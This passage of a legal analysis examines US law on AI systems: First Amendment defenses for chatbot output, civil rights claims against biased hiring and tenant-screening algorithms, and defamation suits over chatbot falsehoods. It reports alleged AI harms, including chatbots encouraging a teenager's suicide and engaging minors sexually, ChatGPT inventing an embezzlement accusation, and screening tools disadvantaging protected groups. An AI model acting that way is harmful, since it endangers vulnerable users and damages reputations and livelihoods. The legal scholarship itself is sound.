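In August 2024, a federal judge ruled on the computer system Tennessee uses to decide who qualifies for Medicaid, which was built mainly by the consulting firm Deloitte. After a trial, the judge found that the system had failed to load relevant data and assigned people to the wrong households, and that the state had violated due process and federal Medicaid and disability law. The defendant was the director of the state's Medicaid program. Deloitte was not sued, and SAS was also not a defendant in the Houston case.

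Agencies also win some of these cases. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), a Wisconsin man challenged a judge's use of COMPAS, a commercial program that scores how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Its developer would not reveal how the program weighted its inputs. Wisconsin's Supreme Court upheld the sentence because the score was not the deciding factor and the man could check the information about himself that went into it, but it required that judges receive written warnings about the program's limits. The difference from Houston seems to be how much weight the score carried. That gives agencies a reason to describe their software as advisory even if officials never overrule it.

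An equal protection claim is harder to prove than a due process claim. Since *Washington v. Davis* (1976), a plaintiff alleging racial discrimination has had to prove that officials intended it, and an algorithm's unequal results are rarely enough to show intent on their own. Money is also hard to get because states are generally immune from damages suits in federal court, although cities and school districts are not.

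State law can sometimes fill this gap. Michigan's unemployment agency used an automated system that wrongly accused tens of thousands of people of fraud between 2013 and 2015. In 2022 the state's Supreme Court let victims seek damages directly under the Michigan constitution, and the state settled for $20 million. In Arkansas, people whose home-care hours were cut by an algorithm did not need to rely on a constitution. A state judge struck down the new system in 2018 because the agency had not given the public proper notice of the rule adopting it.

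### Why a private company can use the First Amendment

State action also explains how a private company can raise a constitutional defense against a private plaintiff. When a court awards damages over something the defendant said, it uses government power to penalize speech, as the Supreme Court established in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), a libel case. Congress could repeal Section 230, but this defense would be harder to remove.

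One of the three main arguments AI companies and their supporters make is that a model's output is the developer's own expression. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about Florida and Texas laws restricting how social media companies moderate posts, the Supreme Court said that selecting and arranging other people's speech can be expressive. Bartholdi (2026) argues in *AI + 1A* that choosing training data, setting a model's objectives and designing its guardrails are expressive choices of the same kind.

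Another argument relies on the user's rights. The Court has often held that people have a right to receive information as well as to speak. On this view, it doesn't matter whether a chatbot means anything by its words, because the person reading them has rights. This argument is more convenient for a company in court, because claiming the chatbot's words as its own would weaken a Section 230 defense, and a jury may then treat those words as the company's. Arguing from users' rights carries less of that risk.

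The third argument is about precedent. For decades courts have rejected suits that blamed books, films, games and music for injuries:

- In *Zamora v. CBS* (1979), a Florida federal court dismissed a teenager's claim that the networks had addicted him to television violence, which he blamed for a killing he had committed.
- In *Watters v. TSR* (1989), a Kentucky federal court ruled against a mother who blamed *Dungeons & Dragons* for her son's suicide.
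- In *Davidson v. Time Warner* (1997), a Texas federal court rejected a suit that blamed a Tupac Shakur album for the killing of a state trooper.

Judges in these cases worried that publishers would produce only the blandest material if they had to pay damages whenever an unstable reader or viewer reacted badly. *Watters* closely resembles Megan Garcia's suit over her son's death. Character.AI's lawyers drew on these cases in their motion to dismiss, and Courthouse News quotes their conclusion: "The medium makes no difference; the First Amendment bars such claims."

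The comparison is weakened, though, by differences between an album and a chatbot. Everyone who bought the Shakur album heard the same songs, written by a person, whereas a chatbot writes new text for one user, in private, in response to what that user has just revealed. The chatbot company may also have a written record that a particular user is suicidal, which a publisher cannot know about a particular reader.

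### What the judge in *Garcia* decided

Judge Anne Conway's order of May 21, 2025, was the first prominent ruling on this defense. Garcia (2025) attached the order to her statement for a Senate subcommittee, *Testimony of Megan Garcia*. The defendants argued that the First Amendment barred every claim. One part of Conway's answer favored the company, and it has received much less attention than the other.

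Conway first held that Character.AI could assert its users' rights. Litigants normally cannot rely on someone else's rights, but courts make exceptions for sellers. She cited a beer vendor whom the Supreme Court allowed to challenge a law against selling beer to young men, and a lecturer who could assert unmarried people's right to contraceptives. Character.AI was in a similar position because the suit would restrict what it distributes to its users.

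Character.AI still had to show that its chatbots' output was speech, and Conway was not convinced. She wrote that the defendants "fail to articulate why words strung together by an LLM are speech." An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI that powers chatbots. The company had pointed out that courts protect video games and social media, but Conway wanted to know how its chatbots resembled them. The Supreme Court protected video games in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011) because they communicate ideas through devices such as characters, dialogue and plot. In her view, the company had not explained how that reasoning applied to text that a model generates.

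Conway then turned to Justice Amy Coney Barrett's separate opinion in *Moody*. Barrett thought that an algorithm that carries out its owner's decision to exclude a certain message implements a human choice. But she asked whether a human would still be making an expressive choice if the owner simply told an AI tool to remove "hateful" content and let the model determine what that meant. Conway thought Character.AI's output looked more like that example "at this stage of the litigation", and was "not prepared to hold" that it was speech.

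The ruling was narrower than either side made it sound. Conway held only that the company had not yet shown that the First Amendment protects AI output, not that such output is unprotected. She cited another Florida decision in which a judge declined to dismiss an early-stage case when there was no binding authority. Garcia's lawyers nevertheless announced, in Tech Justice Law Project's *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025), that the outputs "are not protected speech". Character.AI could have raised the argument again with more evidence, but the parties settled before any appeals court reviewed the order.

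### The criticism

The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech group, filed a brief urging Judge Conway to allow an immediate appeal. FIRE (2025) argued that arranging words into intelligible messages is the essence of speech, whatever tool does it. It also argued that Conway had overlooked the developers who choose the training material and adjust the model until it produces what they want, and the users who steer it with their prompts.

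FIRE also thought that Judge Conway relied too heavily on Barrett, who wrote only for herself and said only that the answer "might" be different. FIRE is right, and this matters because Conway spent only a few lines explaining why Character.AI resembled Barrett's example. But the objection has limited force, since Conway was declining to decide the question and needed only a reason for doubt.

The brief is more persuasive on defamation. If a chatbot's words are not speech, it is hard to see how they can be a false statement of fact, yet plaintiffs across the country are suing over false statements by chatbots. FIRE also warned that a broad ruling could let governments, for example, order AI systems to leave the Tuskegee Airmen, the Black military pilots of the Second World War, out of their answers. A court could avoid that result by letting users assert their right to receive information,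 which Conway had already said Character.AI could do on their behalf. The remaining question was whether the output counted as speech, which a judge would probably find much easier to answer if the government were censoring the output for its viewpoint.

FIRE is less convincing when it treats model output as something the developer intended. It relied on *Angelilli v. Activision Blizzard* (2025), in which an Illinois federal judge applied the First Amendment to a suit over allegedly addictive video games because their algorithms "generated words and images its human creators intended". Game studios usually intend the lines their characters speak, but Character.AI is unlikely to say that it intended what its chatbot told Sewell Setzer on the night he died.

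Commentators outside FIRE agreed with its conclusion. *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, called the ruling unfortunate. Appeals judges have often protected new media, so a rule that chatbot text is never speech seems unlikely to last.

### Content and design

Even if chatbot text is speech, a plaintiff can try to sue over defects in the app instead. Conway allowed Garcia's product claims to proceed only so far as they arose from such defects and not from the ideas expressed in the app. Garcia had complained about what the characters said about sex and suicide, but she had also alleged that the app did not verify users' ages, had no adequate way to report problems and gave its characters human mannerisms. Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of these alleged defects.

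The *Angelilli* judge distrusted this kind of argument. The plaintiffs said the studios could have fixed the addictive features without changing any content, and he compared this to forbidding authors to end chapters on cliffhangers. The comparison works for only some features. Character.AI could check ages without changing what its characters say to adults, but removing their human mannerisms would change how they talk, so a claim about mannerisms is much closer to a claim about content.

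### Speech that the First Amendment does not protect

Some speech gets little or no First Amendment protection, but these exceptions are hard to apply to chatbots. Under *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the government can punish incitement only if the speaker intends to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. A chatbot that encourages suicide in a late-night conversation may well be likely to succeed. But its developer almost certainly did not intend that, and suicide is generally not a crime.

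The exception for speech integral to a crime, which dates from *Giboney v. Empire Storage* (1949), is more promising for plaintiffs. Massachusetts's highest court applied it in 2019 when it upheld Michelle Carter's conviction for involuntary manslaughter. As a teenager, she had pressed her boyfriend by phone and text to kill himself. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a federal appeals court let the families of murder victims sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers, but the publisher had conceded, for purposes of that ruling, that it intended to help criminals. An AI company is unlikely to concede that, so a plaintiff would need evidence of what the company knew.

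States may also block minors' access to sexual material that adults have a right to see, and in June 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires pornographic websites to check visitors' ages. A company defending sexual conversations between its chatbot and a 14-year-old therefore has a much weaker First Amendment argument than one defending its chatbot's political statements.

### The Florida State University cases

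The next test may come from the suits over the Florida State University shooting, where the people harmed never used the chatbot. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss three of the suits. According to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*, the company contends that chatbots are not liable for the criminal use of factual information. Its spokesman had earlier said in PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting* that the answers were factual and widely available on the internet. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that one victim's widow has responded that OpenAI can't use the First Amendment to shield its conduct.

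OpenAI has a better First Amendment argument than Character.AI had in *Garcia*, because courts strongly protect the publication of true, public information. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), the Ninth Circuit refused to hold a publisher liable even for false information, after two people who relied on its mushroom encyclopedia needed liver transplants. The widow's best reply is probably that an encyclopedia does not answer follow-up questions from a man planning an attack. No ruling on OpenAI's argument had been reported by early December 2026.

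## Can civil rights law reach biased AI?

Civil rights law can reach AI that helps decide who gets a job, a home or a loan, but it rarely reaches AI that only writes something bigoted. Most of these statutes bind private companies, so plaintiffs need not show state action. It is harder to prove that a system disadvantages a group, and to hold its developer liable as well as the employer or landlord that used it.

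### The activities each law covers

Congress has never banned discrimination in general. It has banned it in particular activities, against particular groups. SecretEdu, the imaginary learning app whose users attack people at an LGBTQIA+ parade, falls outside every one of the main federal laws:

| Law | Activity | Protected traits | Why the SecretEdu victims lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 | Employment | Race, color, religion, sex, national origin | They were not the company's workers or applicants |
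| Age Discrimination in Employment Act (ADEA) | Employment | Age 40 and over | Same reason |
| Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) | Employment, public services, businesses open to the public | Disability | The hostility had nothing to do with disability |
| Fair Housing Act | Renting, selling and financing homes | Race, color, religion, sex, national origin, disability, having children | Nobody lost a home |
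| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Credit | Race, color, religion, sex, national origin, marital status, age, public assistance | Nobody lost a loan |
| Title II of the 1964 act | Hotels, restaurants, theaters and similar places | Race, color, religion, national origin | It omits sex and sexual orientation, and nobody refused them service |
| Titles VI and IX | Programs that receive federal money | Race, color, national origin (VI); sex, in education (IX) | The company takes no federal money |

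Title IX is the closest fit if a federally funded school made its students use the app, but the defendant would then be the school. A student would have to show that officials knew about severe harassment and did almost nothing. The adults attacked at the parade would have no claim.

Cheong and colleagues gave civil rights law low ratings, which are fair for their five stories. But none of those stories involves an AI that chooses among applicants for jobs, homes or loans, where these laws are strongest.

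The same bias can be legal in one setting and illegal in another. Cheong and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, completed sentences about people's work by making a man a car salesman and a woman a prostitute. No federal civil rights law lets a woman sue over that sentence. If an employer used the same model to screen résumés and it ranked women lower, Title VII would apply. Housing is a partial exception, because the Fair Housing Act also bans discriminatory statements about a rental. A landlord's chatbot that tells a caller the building doesn't want children may break the law even if no one has applied.

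Some state laws cover far more businesses. California's Unruh Civil Rights Act applies to all business establishments and protects sexual orientation, but it still requires some denial of equal treatment. In *Bouck v. Meta*, the stock-scam case in which Meta lost its Section 230 defense, the investors also alleged that Meta's tools had targeted them because of their race or national origin. They relied on *Liapes*, an earlier California case in which a woman complained that Facebook had withheld ads from her because of her protected traits. Goldman reports that Judge Seeborg rejected the investors' claim because they had been shown the harmful ads, which he thought was the opposite of exclusion.

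I would not read *Bouck* as a rule for every civil rights law. Courts have allowed claims under the housing and credit laws against lenders that aimed predatory loans at minority neighborhoods, a practice known as reverse redlining. An AI tool that steered predatory mortgages toward Black borrowers could therefore lead to liability even if it excluded no one.

### Intent and effect

Plaintiffs can prove discrimination in two main ways. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected trait. Disparate impact means that a neutral practice disproportionately harms a protected group without adequate justification. Only disparate treatment requires the plaintiff to prove intent.

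The Supreme Court recognized disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). Duke Power required a high-school diploma or passing test scores for its better jobs, which excluded far more Black workers than white ones. The company could not show that either requirement predicted job performance. Congress wrote the theory into Title VII in 1991. The Court later accepted it under the ADEA and, in 2015, under the Fair Housing Act.

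Disparate impact claims fit AI better than claims that require proof of intent, because a developer rarely wants its system to discriminate. A model trained on a company's past hires can learn to favor people who resemble them, using clues such as a college, a zip code or a gap in employment, even if nobody gives it an applicant's race. Burrows (2026) used to chair the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, she argues that such systems can reject qualified people for reasons that even the employer can't explain. If nobody can explain a rejection, proving intent is close to impossible.

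A worker who wins a disparate impact claim under Title VII can get back pay and a court order, but not punitive damages or damages for distress, which Congress reserved for intentional discrimination.

### The four-fifths rule

Plaintiffs start by comparing pass rates. Suppose an AI screen passes 60 of 100 applicants from one group and 40 of 100 from another. The second group's pass rate is 67% of the first group's. Under the four-fifths rule, a ratio below 80% is generally treated as evidence of disparate impact. The screen would have needed to pass 48 applicants from the second group to reach 80%.

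The rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which federal agencies adopted in 1978. It is a rule of thumb, and a ratio below 0.8 does not by itself make an employer liable. It also ignores the number of applicants. If the screen passed 6 of 10 people from one group and 4 of 10 from the other, the ratio would still be 0.67, but chance could easily explain the gap. With 100 people in each group and the same pass rates, a gap that large would arise by chance only about once in 200 times.

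The opposite error, missing a real disparity, matters more for AI because one system may screen millions of people. If it passes 60,000 of 100,000 applicants from one group and 55,000 of 100,000 from another, the ratio is 0.92, well above the 0.8 threshold. Yet 5,000 fewer people from the second group passed, a gap that chance could not plausibly produce. Courts therefore also consider statistical significance, and the Guidelines allow smaller differences to count.

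*Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) cites Stanford research which found that a hiring tool can pass a bias audit in the aggregate and still systematically screen out people from particular groups. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the Supreme Court ruled that an employer cannot defend a biased first screen by hiring a balanced workforce at the end.

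### The employer's justification and the alternative

The plaintiff must also identify the practice that caused the gap. Under Title VII, the employer then has to prove that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. It might do so by showing that applicants with high scores later performed better at work. Showing only that the model's choices resemble those of the employer's past recruiters would be much weaker, since the recruiters may have been biased.

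If the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that meets the employer's needs but that the employer refuses to adopt. Suppose the developer in the example retrained the model without employment gaps, and it then passed 58 and 52 applicants, a ratio of 0.90, while predicting performance just as well. An employer that kept using the old version would risk losing the case.

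This step could be especially useful against AI because developers can often train several models that are about equally accurate but affect groups differently. Finding these models takes access to the original model and its data, so the plaintiff usually needs discovery and an expert. Since 1991 Title VII has barred employers from using different cutoff scores for different races, so a developer can't fix the bias just by lowering the cutoff for one group.

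Age claims are harder. Under the ADEA the employer needs to show only that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age.

### Reaching the developer: SafeRent

An employer or landlord remains responsible for the tools it uses. Whether the developer is liable too depends on the statute. The Fair Housing Act mostly bans conduct regardless of who commits it, and its ban on making housing "unavailable" can cover a company that is not a landlord.

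Mary Louis and Monica Douglas, two Black women who used housing vouchers, relied on that breadth when they sued SafeRent Solutions, which scores rental applicants. According to Cohen Milstein, a law firm that represented them, the score ignored vouchers even though public agencies paid an average of more than 73% of a voucher holder's rent directly to the landlord. The plaintiffs alleged that this disproportionately harmed Black and Hispanic applicants. SafeRent replied that landlords made the final decision. ABC News' *Class action lawsuit on AI-related discrimination reaches final settlement* reports that the judge refused to dismiss the case on that ground, after the Justice Department filed a statement arguing that SafeRent's algorithm still played a role in access to housing.

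The case settled for $2.275 million, so no court decided whether the score was discriminatory. The judge approved the deal on November 20, 2024. For five years, SafeRent must not give landlords a score or an accept-or-decline recommendation for voucher holders. Bloomberg Law's *SafeRent's $2.3 Million Deal in AI Screening Tool Suit Approved* (2024) adds that landlords requesting a score must certify that the applicant doesn't have a voucher. These restrictions probably matter more than the money, which is small when divided among the class members.

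### Reaching the developer: *Mobley v. Workday*

Employment law is harder to use against a developer because it mainly regulates employers. The leading case is against Workday, whose software collects and screens job applications for other companies.

Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression. He has a finance degree from Morehouse, a historically Black college, and says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform from 2017 on and got none of them. One was for work he was already doing at the same company as a contractor. He applied for another at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected within the hour. He sued Workday in 2023. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the court dismissed his complaint in January 2024 but let him try again.

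Mobley's second attempt partly succeeded. In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California noted that the federal employment laws define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. Companies had allegedly delegated a traditional hiring function to Workday by letting its tools reject applicants or move them forward. That would make Workday their agent and directly liable, even though software did the work instead of a person.

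Lin considered a hypothetical vendor that builds a tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges without the employers' knowledge. Workday's lawyer conceded that an employer who didn't know could not be liable for intentional discrimination. Lin reasoned that nobody would then be liable unless the vendor could be held liable as the employers' agent.

She also limited who counts as an agent. If an employer sorts applicants by birthdate in a spreadsheet and deletes everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker is not its agent, because the program takes no part in deciding whom to hire. The developer of a general-purpose chatbot could fall into either category. A developer that sells a résumé-ranking service looks like Workday, while one whose chatbot a recruiter happens to ask for advice looks more like the spreadsheet company.

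Lin rejected Mobley's argument that Workday was an employment agency, since it did not find candidates for employers, and dismissed his intentional discrimination claims. His disparate impact claims survived on little evidence. Lin compared his 100 rejections to a single employer rejecting 100 similar applicants. His rejections may be enough for a complaint, but they can't show how the software treats other applicants.

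#### The collective

In May 2025 Lin let Mobley notify other applicants since September 2020 who were aged 40 and over, so that they could join his age claim. People must opt in to an ADEA collective action, whereas a class action usually includes everyone who fits its definition unless they opt out.

Workday objected that employers use its features differently and that the group might include hundreds of millions of people. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), Lin answered that allegedly widespread discrimination was no reason to withhold notice. Lin also reasoned that everyone in the group shared the question of whether the system disadvantaged older applicants, even if employers gave its recommendations different weight. The decision was preliminary and applied a lenient standard.

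Workday then argued that the ADEA lets only employees, not job applicants, bring disparate impact claims. Two federal appeals courts, the Seventh and Eleventh Circuits, have taken that view in other cases, but HR Dive reports that Lin rejected it in March 2026. In July she refused to let Workday appeal immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. This argument is probably the biggest legal threat to the age claim, and the Ninth Circuit may not consider it until after a trial.

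In June 2026 Lin also allowed applicants who live outside California to bring claims under the state's employment discrimination law, because Workday allegedly runs its tools from its headquarters there. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that she relied on *Raines*, a 2023 California Supreme Court decision that makes an employer's business agents liable for their own conduct. A plaintiff therefore does not have to prove that each employer also broke the law. The ruling could matter well beyond Workday, since many AI developers are in California. Lin also let one plaintiff argue that the software uses signs of medical leave as a stand-in for disability.

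#### The motions pending in December 2026

On November 10, 2026, Workday asked Lin to break up the collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined, and to refuse to certify classes based on race, sex, age and disability. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday says there is no evidence that its AI ever scored most of the people who joined. It also says that the three features at issue came from two companies, which trained them on different data, and that each customer chooses whether to switch them on. Workday adds that the data from discovery do not include applicants' ages and that the plaintiffs' expert offered no opinion on causation.

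Workday's most damaging point is its claim that the plaintiffs described the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had enabled one of the features as from nearly 500 that had not. If that is right, the AI may not explain the rejections. But applicants' descriptions don't measure pass rates, and someone rejected by nearly every employer could miss a real effect. Missing ages may also be less of an obstacle than they seem, since a graduation year on a résumé, such as Mobley's 1995, gives a fair estimate.

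Lin has scheduled a hearing for March 9, 2027, and will examine the evidence more strictly than she did in 2025. If she breaks up the collective, its members would have to sue one by one, and few would find that worth the cost. Workday denies discriminating and says its technology considers only job qualifications. No court has found that Workday discriminated.

### The federal retreat

The EEOC supported Mobley in 2024. On April 23, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order telling agencies to stop using disparate impact as far as the law allows. Several have since changed their rules or practices:

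- The EEOC stopped investigating disparate impact complaints. Epstein Becker Green, an employment law firm, reports that the only commissioner appointed by a Democrat objected, citing biased AI hiring tools. The agency also plans to rescind the Uniform Guidelines, which contain the four-fifths rule. Ogletree Deakins, another employment firm, says that its agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027.
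- The Justice Department in December 2025 and the Education Department in July 2026 removed disparate impact from their rules for recipients of federal money.
- The Department of Housing and Urban Development proposed in January 2026 to delete its fair housing test for disparate impact. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor (2026) points out that the department did not call such claims invalid, and would leave them to the courts.
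- The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which oversees lenders, went further. In November 2025 it proposed a rule stating that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not authorize disparate impact claims at all.

The most ambitious step came on June 9, 2026, when the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which gives legal advice to the executive branch, concluded that the EEOC's reading of Title VII was unconstitutional. Its main objection is that employers will make decisions based on race to avoid liability for unequal results, known as disparate impact liability. Justice Antonin Scalia raised a similar concern in 2009, when he warned that disparate impact and equal protection would eventually conflict.

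The opinion's practical proposals are harder to defend. According to Ogletree Deakins, the office would presume that aptitude tests and similar procedures are job-related. But Title VII requires the employer to "demonstrate" job-relatedness, and Congress defined that word to include the burden of persuading the court. The constitutional objection is also much weaker for age claims, because courts do not treat age as a suspect classification, so Mobley's age collective is safer than a race claim would be.

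### Why private suits survive

Workers can still bring disparate impact claims under Title VII because Congress wrote that liability into the statute and let injured people sue. An executive order can't repeal a statute, and the June opinion lacks the force of law, as Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) notes, though the firm expects employers to try the opinion's arguments in court. A worker must still file a charge with the EEOC before suing, but can go to court even if the agency does nothing. The worker then loses the benefit of the agency's power to demand records, which is a serious loss when the evidence is inside someone else's software.

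Protection is less secure under other laws. The Fair Housing Act also allows private suits, and the Supreme Court has approved disparate impact claims under it. The Court has never decided whether the credit statute allows such claims, so borrowers are more exposed to the CFPB's change. People harmed by federally funded programs have lost the most. In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), the Court held that individuals can't sue over disparate impact under Title VI, so when agencies delete their disparate impact rules, nobody can bring those claims.

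States can still enforce their own laws. The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA, 2026) reports that fourteen attorneys general said in September guidance that they would keep enforcing federal and state civil rights protections.

### State rules that go further

Illinois has one of the most useful laws for job applicants. Since January 1, 2026, its Human Rights Act has barred employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, and from using zip codes as a stand-in for protected traits. Employers must also tell people when they use AI in employment decisions. Applicants can sue after going through the state's civil rights agency. However, the law's new duties apply to employers, not developers.

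California's rules come closer to covering developers. Since October 1, 2025, state regulations have applied California's employment discrimination law to automated decision systems, and an employer's agent can include a company that uses these systems to perform hiring functions for it. Employers must keep the relevant records for four years, and a court can consider whether anyone tested the system for bias. Those records may help plaintiffs more than any change in the legal standard.

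Connecticut's SB 5, in effect since October 1, 2026, bars employers from defending a discrimination claim by blaming AI, according to Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*. That defense was already weak, since employers are generally responsible for the tools they choose. New York City requires annual bias audits of some automated hiring tools, with penalties of up to $1,500 a day per violation. But a December 2025 state audit criticized the city's enforcement. The city had found one problem at 32 companies, while the auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies.

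Colorado's 2024 law is the broadest. It required both developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination in important decisions, such as those on jobs, housing, loans, insurance and health care. The legislature postponed its start from February to June 30, 2026, and lawmakers kept working on a narrower replacement, so companies' duties may differ from the 2024 text. The 2024 act left enforcement to the attorney general and gave individuals no right to sue under it, so a rejected applicant in Denver would still have to sue under the older civil rights laws.

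## Can someone sue over a false statement a chatbot made about them?

Yes, and judges have let several such suits go forward, but as of early December 2026 no US verdict or appellate ruling on a chatbot's words had been reported. Defamation, called libel when written, is a false statement of fact that damages someone's reputation. Fault is usually the hardest element to prove, because it depends on what the defendant knew or should have known, and nobody at the company wrote the statement or read it before the user did.

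### The elements of defamation

The wording varies by state, but a plaintiff generally has to prove that:

1. the defendant made a false statement of fact that would harm a reputation;
2. the statement was about the plaintiff;
3. someone else received it, which lawyers call publication;
4. the defendant was at fault;
5. the statement caused damage, unless the law presumes damage.

A defamation claim requires a false statement of fact, and an opinion, however offensive, is not one. In 2023 Robby Starbuck, who campaigns against corporate diversity programs, found that Google's Bard chatbot would argue for his execution. He is not seeking damages for that, but he is suing over 22 outputs from 2025 that made factual claims about him, such as that several women had accused him of sexual assault and that he had a criminal record. Judge Meghan Adams of the Delaware Superior Court lists these outputs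 in *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), and Google does not contend that any of them is true.

A slur on a large group fails on the second element. If a chatbot writes that the followers of some religion are criminals, the reader learns nothing about any one of them. Members of a small group can sometimes sue. In *Neiman-Marcus v. Lait* (1952), a book alleged sexual misconduct among the staff of a Dallas department store. A New York federal judge let 15 of the store's 25 salesmen sue, but not 30 of its 382 saleswomen. Cheong and colleagues therefore gave defamation claims little chance against SecretEdu, where the hostility is toward a group, and a better chance against Argumenta, where the abuse is aimed at particular people. Argumenta's victims would still need a false factual claim, since an insult isn't enough.

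In defamation law, a statement is published once one person other than the plaintiff reads it. OpenAI's description of ChatGPT as a drafting tool therefore does little to help it here, because a journalist who reads a draft is already a third person. But people often discover these errors by typing in their own names, and if nobody else saw the answer, they have no claim.

### *Walters v. OpenAI*

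On May 3, 2023, journalist Fred Riehl was looking into a lawsuit that the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, had brought against Washington State's attorney general. He gave ChatGPT a link to the complaint and asked for a summary. ChatGPT displayed warnings that it could not open the link and had no information from the period when the group sued. It produced a summary anyway, with the invented claim that the lawsuit accused Walters, a radio host with ties to the foundation, of embezzling its money. Riehl, who sat on the foundation's board, found the claim suspicious, knew within about 90 minutes that it was false, and never published it.

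Walters sued over what Riehl had read. Judge Tracie Cason, who had denied OpenAI's motion to dismiss, granted the company summary judgment on May 19, 2025. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, sets out her reasoning in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* (2025):

- A reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the summary as fact. He had seen ChatGPT invent things before, and the warnings told him that this answer in particular was unreliable. He also did not believe it.
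- Walters had no evidence of negligence. He did not show what precautions a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have taken, or that OpenAI had failed to take them. He argued that it was careless to release a program that OpenAI knew would make things up, but Cason replied that this would make the company liable for every error no matter how careful it was.
- Walters was a public figure, with 1.2 million listeners for each 15-minute segment of his show, so he had to prove actual malice. That means showing that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. OpenAI's expert testified that the company's efforts to reduce errors led the industry, and Walters did not rebut him.
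- Walters admitted that he had suffered no actual damages. He could not get punitive damages because he had never asked OpenAI for a correction or retraction.

Goldman thinks Walters v. OpenAI was too weak a case to offer much guidance, and he is probably right. Walters lost partly because of who read the summary and partly because of what his lawyers left out. The negligence ruling is the most useful part for AI companies, but Goldman points out that a company as large as OpenAI more or less sets the industry standard that judges would use to measure its care.

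### Does a warning stop readers from believing the output?

A libel claim fails if no reasonable reader would take the words as fact. The televangelist Jerry Falwell lost his libel claim against *Hustler* magazine because the jury thought nobody would believe its parody, in which he had sex with his mother in an outhouse. OpenAI made the same argument in *Walters*, citing the notice below the box where Riehl typed, which warned that ChatGPT "may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts."

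Parody is a poor comparison because its readers know that the whole thing is a joke. A general warning doesn't tell chatbot users which sentence is wrong, and people use chatbots because most of the answers are right. Henderson and colleagues add that false accusations look just like true ones, down to made-up quotations from respected newspapers. An older version of ChatGPT produced a false claim that one of the co-authors, Mark Lemley, had been found liable for misappropriating trade secrets, a subject he has written academic articles about. According to the paper, models tend to be accurate about people who appear often in their training data, such as Richard Nixon, and to guess about everyone else. Private people are thus more exposed to these errors, and readers have less public information to check them against.

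Law professor Eugene Volokh wrote the first long study of the subject, *Large Libel Models?* (2023). He argued that a general warning about errors should not protect an AI company from liability, since people have long been liable for repeating a rumor even when they label it as one.

Judges have been reluctant to rule on disclaimers before discovery. In *Starbuck*, Google argued that its disclaimers meant nobody could reasonably have relied on the answers. Judge Adams declined to consider them because she had no evidence of what users had seen. She also noted that Delaware law does not require the recipient to have believed the statement. Google had made the same argument in Illinois, in a lawsuit brought by the author James Keene. Mealey's reported in January 2026 that Google told the judge ordinary users would not think its AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of search results, conveyed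 facts. In September Judge Thomas Durkin let part of Keene's case proceed, finding that the parties disputed whether a disclaimer had appeared.

### Who is at fault when no person wrote the sentence?

How much fault a plaintiff must prove depends on who they are. *New York Times v. Sullivan* required public officials to prove actual malice by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than "more likely than not", and later cases extended this requirement to public figures. Someone prominent in only one controversy is a public figure for statements about that controversy. Under *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), private individuals usually need to prove only negligence.

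Actual malice is a state of mind, and a plaintiff suing an organization has to trace it to the particular people responsible for the publication. At a newspaper these are reporters and editors, but at an AI company nobody reviews the chatbot's answer, and the model has no beliefs that a court could examine. The Supreme Court also held in *St. Amant v. Thompson* (1968) that recklessness requires serious doubts about the truth of the publication, and knowing that a chatbot sometimes makes things up is not the same as doubting a particular statement. Plaintiffs therefore have to look for a human decision made before the answer, such as a design choice, or after it, such as ignoring a complaint.

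Under Volokh's negligence theory, a company that could have designed its software to guard against false statements at reasonable cost, and didn't, was negligent even if nobody there knew about the particular error. He suggested that the software could check an answer before showing it to the user, confirming that any quoted words appear in a real source and that any cited article exists. The company could also block a false accusation once someone had reported it.

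Cheong and colleagues objected that finding a supporting source in the training data does not count as sufficient care. The data include rumors, satire and lies, so a match shows only that the model did not invent the claim. They are right under ordinary negligence principles, since a newspaper could not defend an accusation of fraud by saying that it had seen the accusation on a message board. The objection may matter less in practice, because Section 230 could protect a company whose chatbot accurately repeats someone else's lie.

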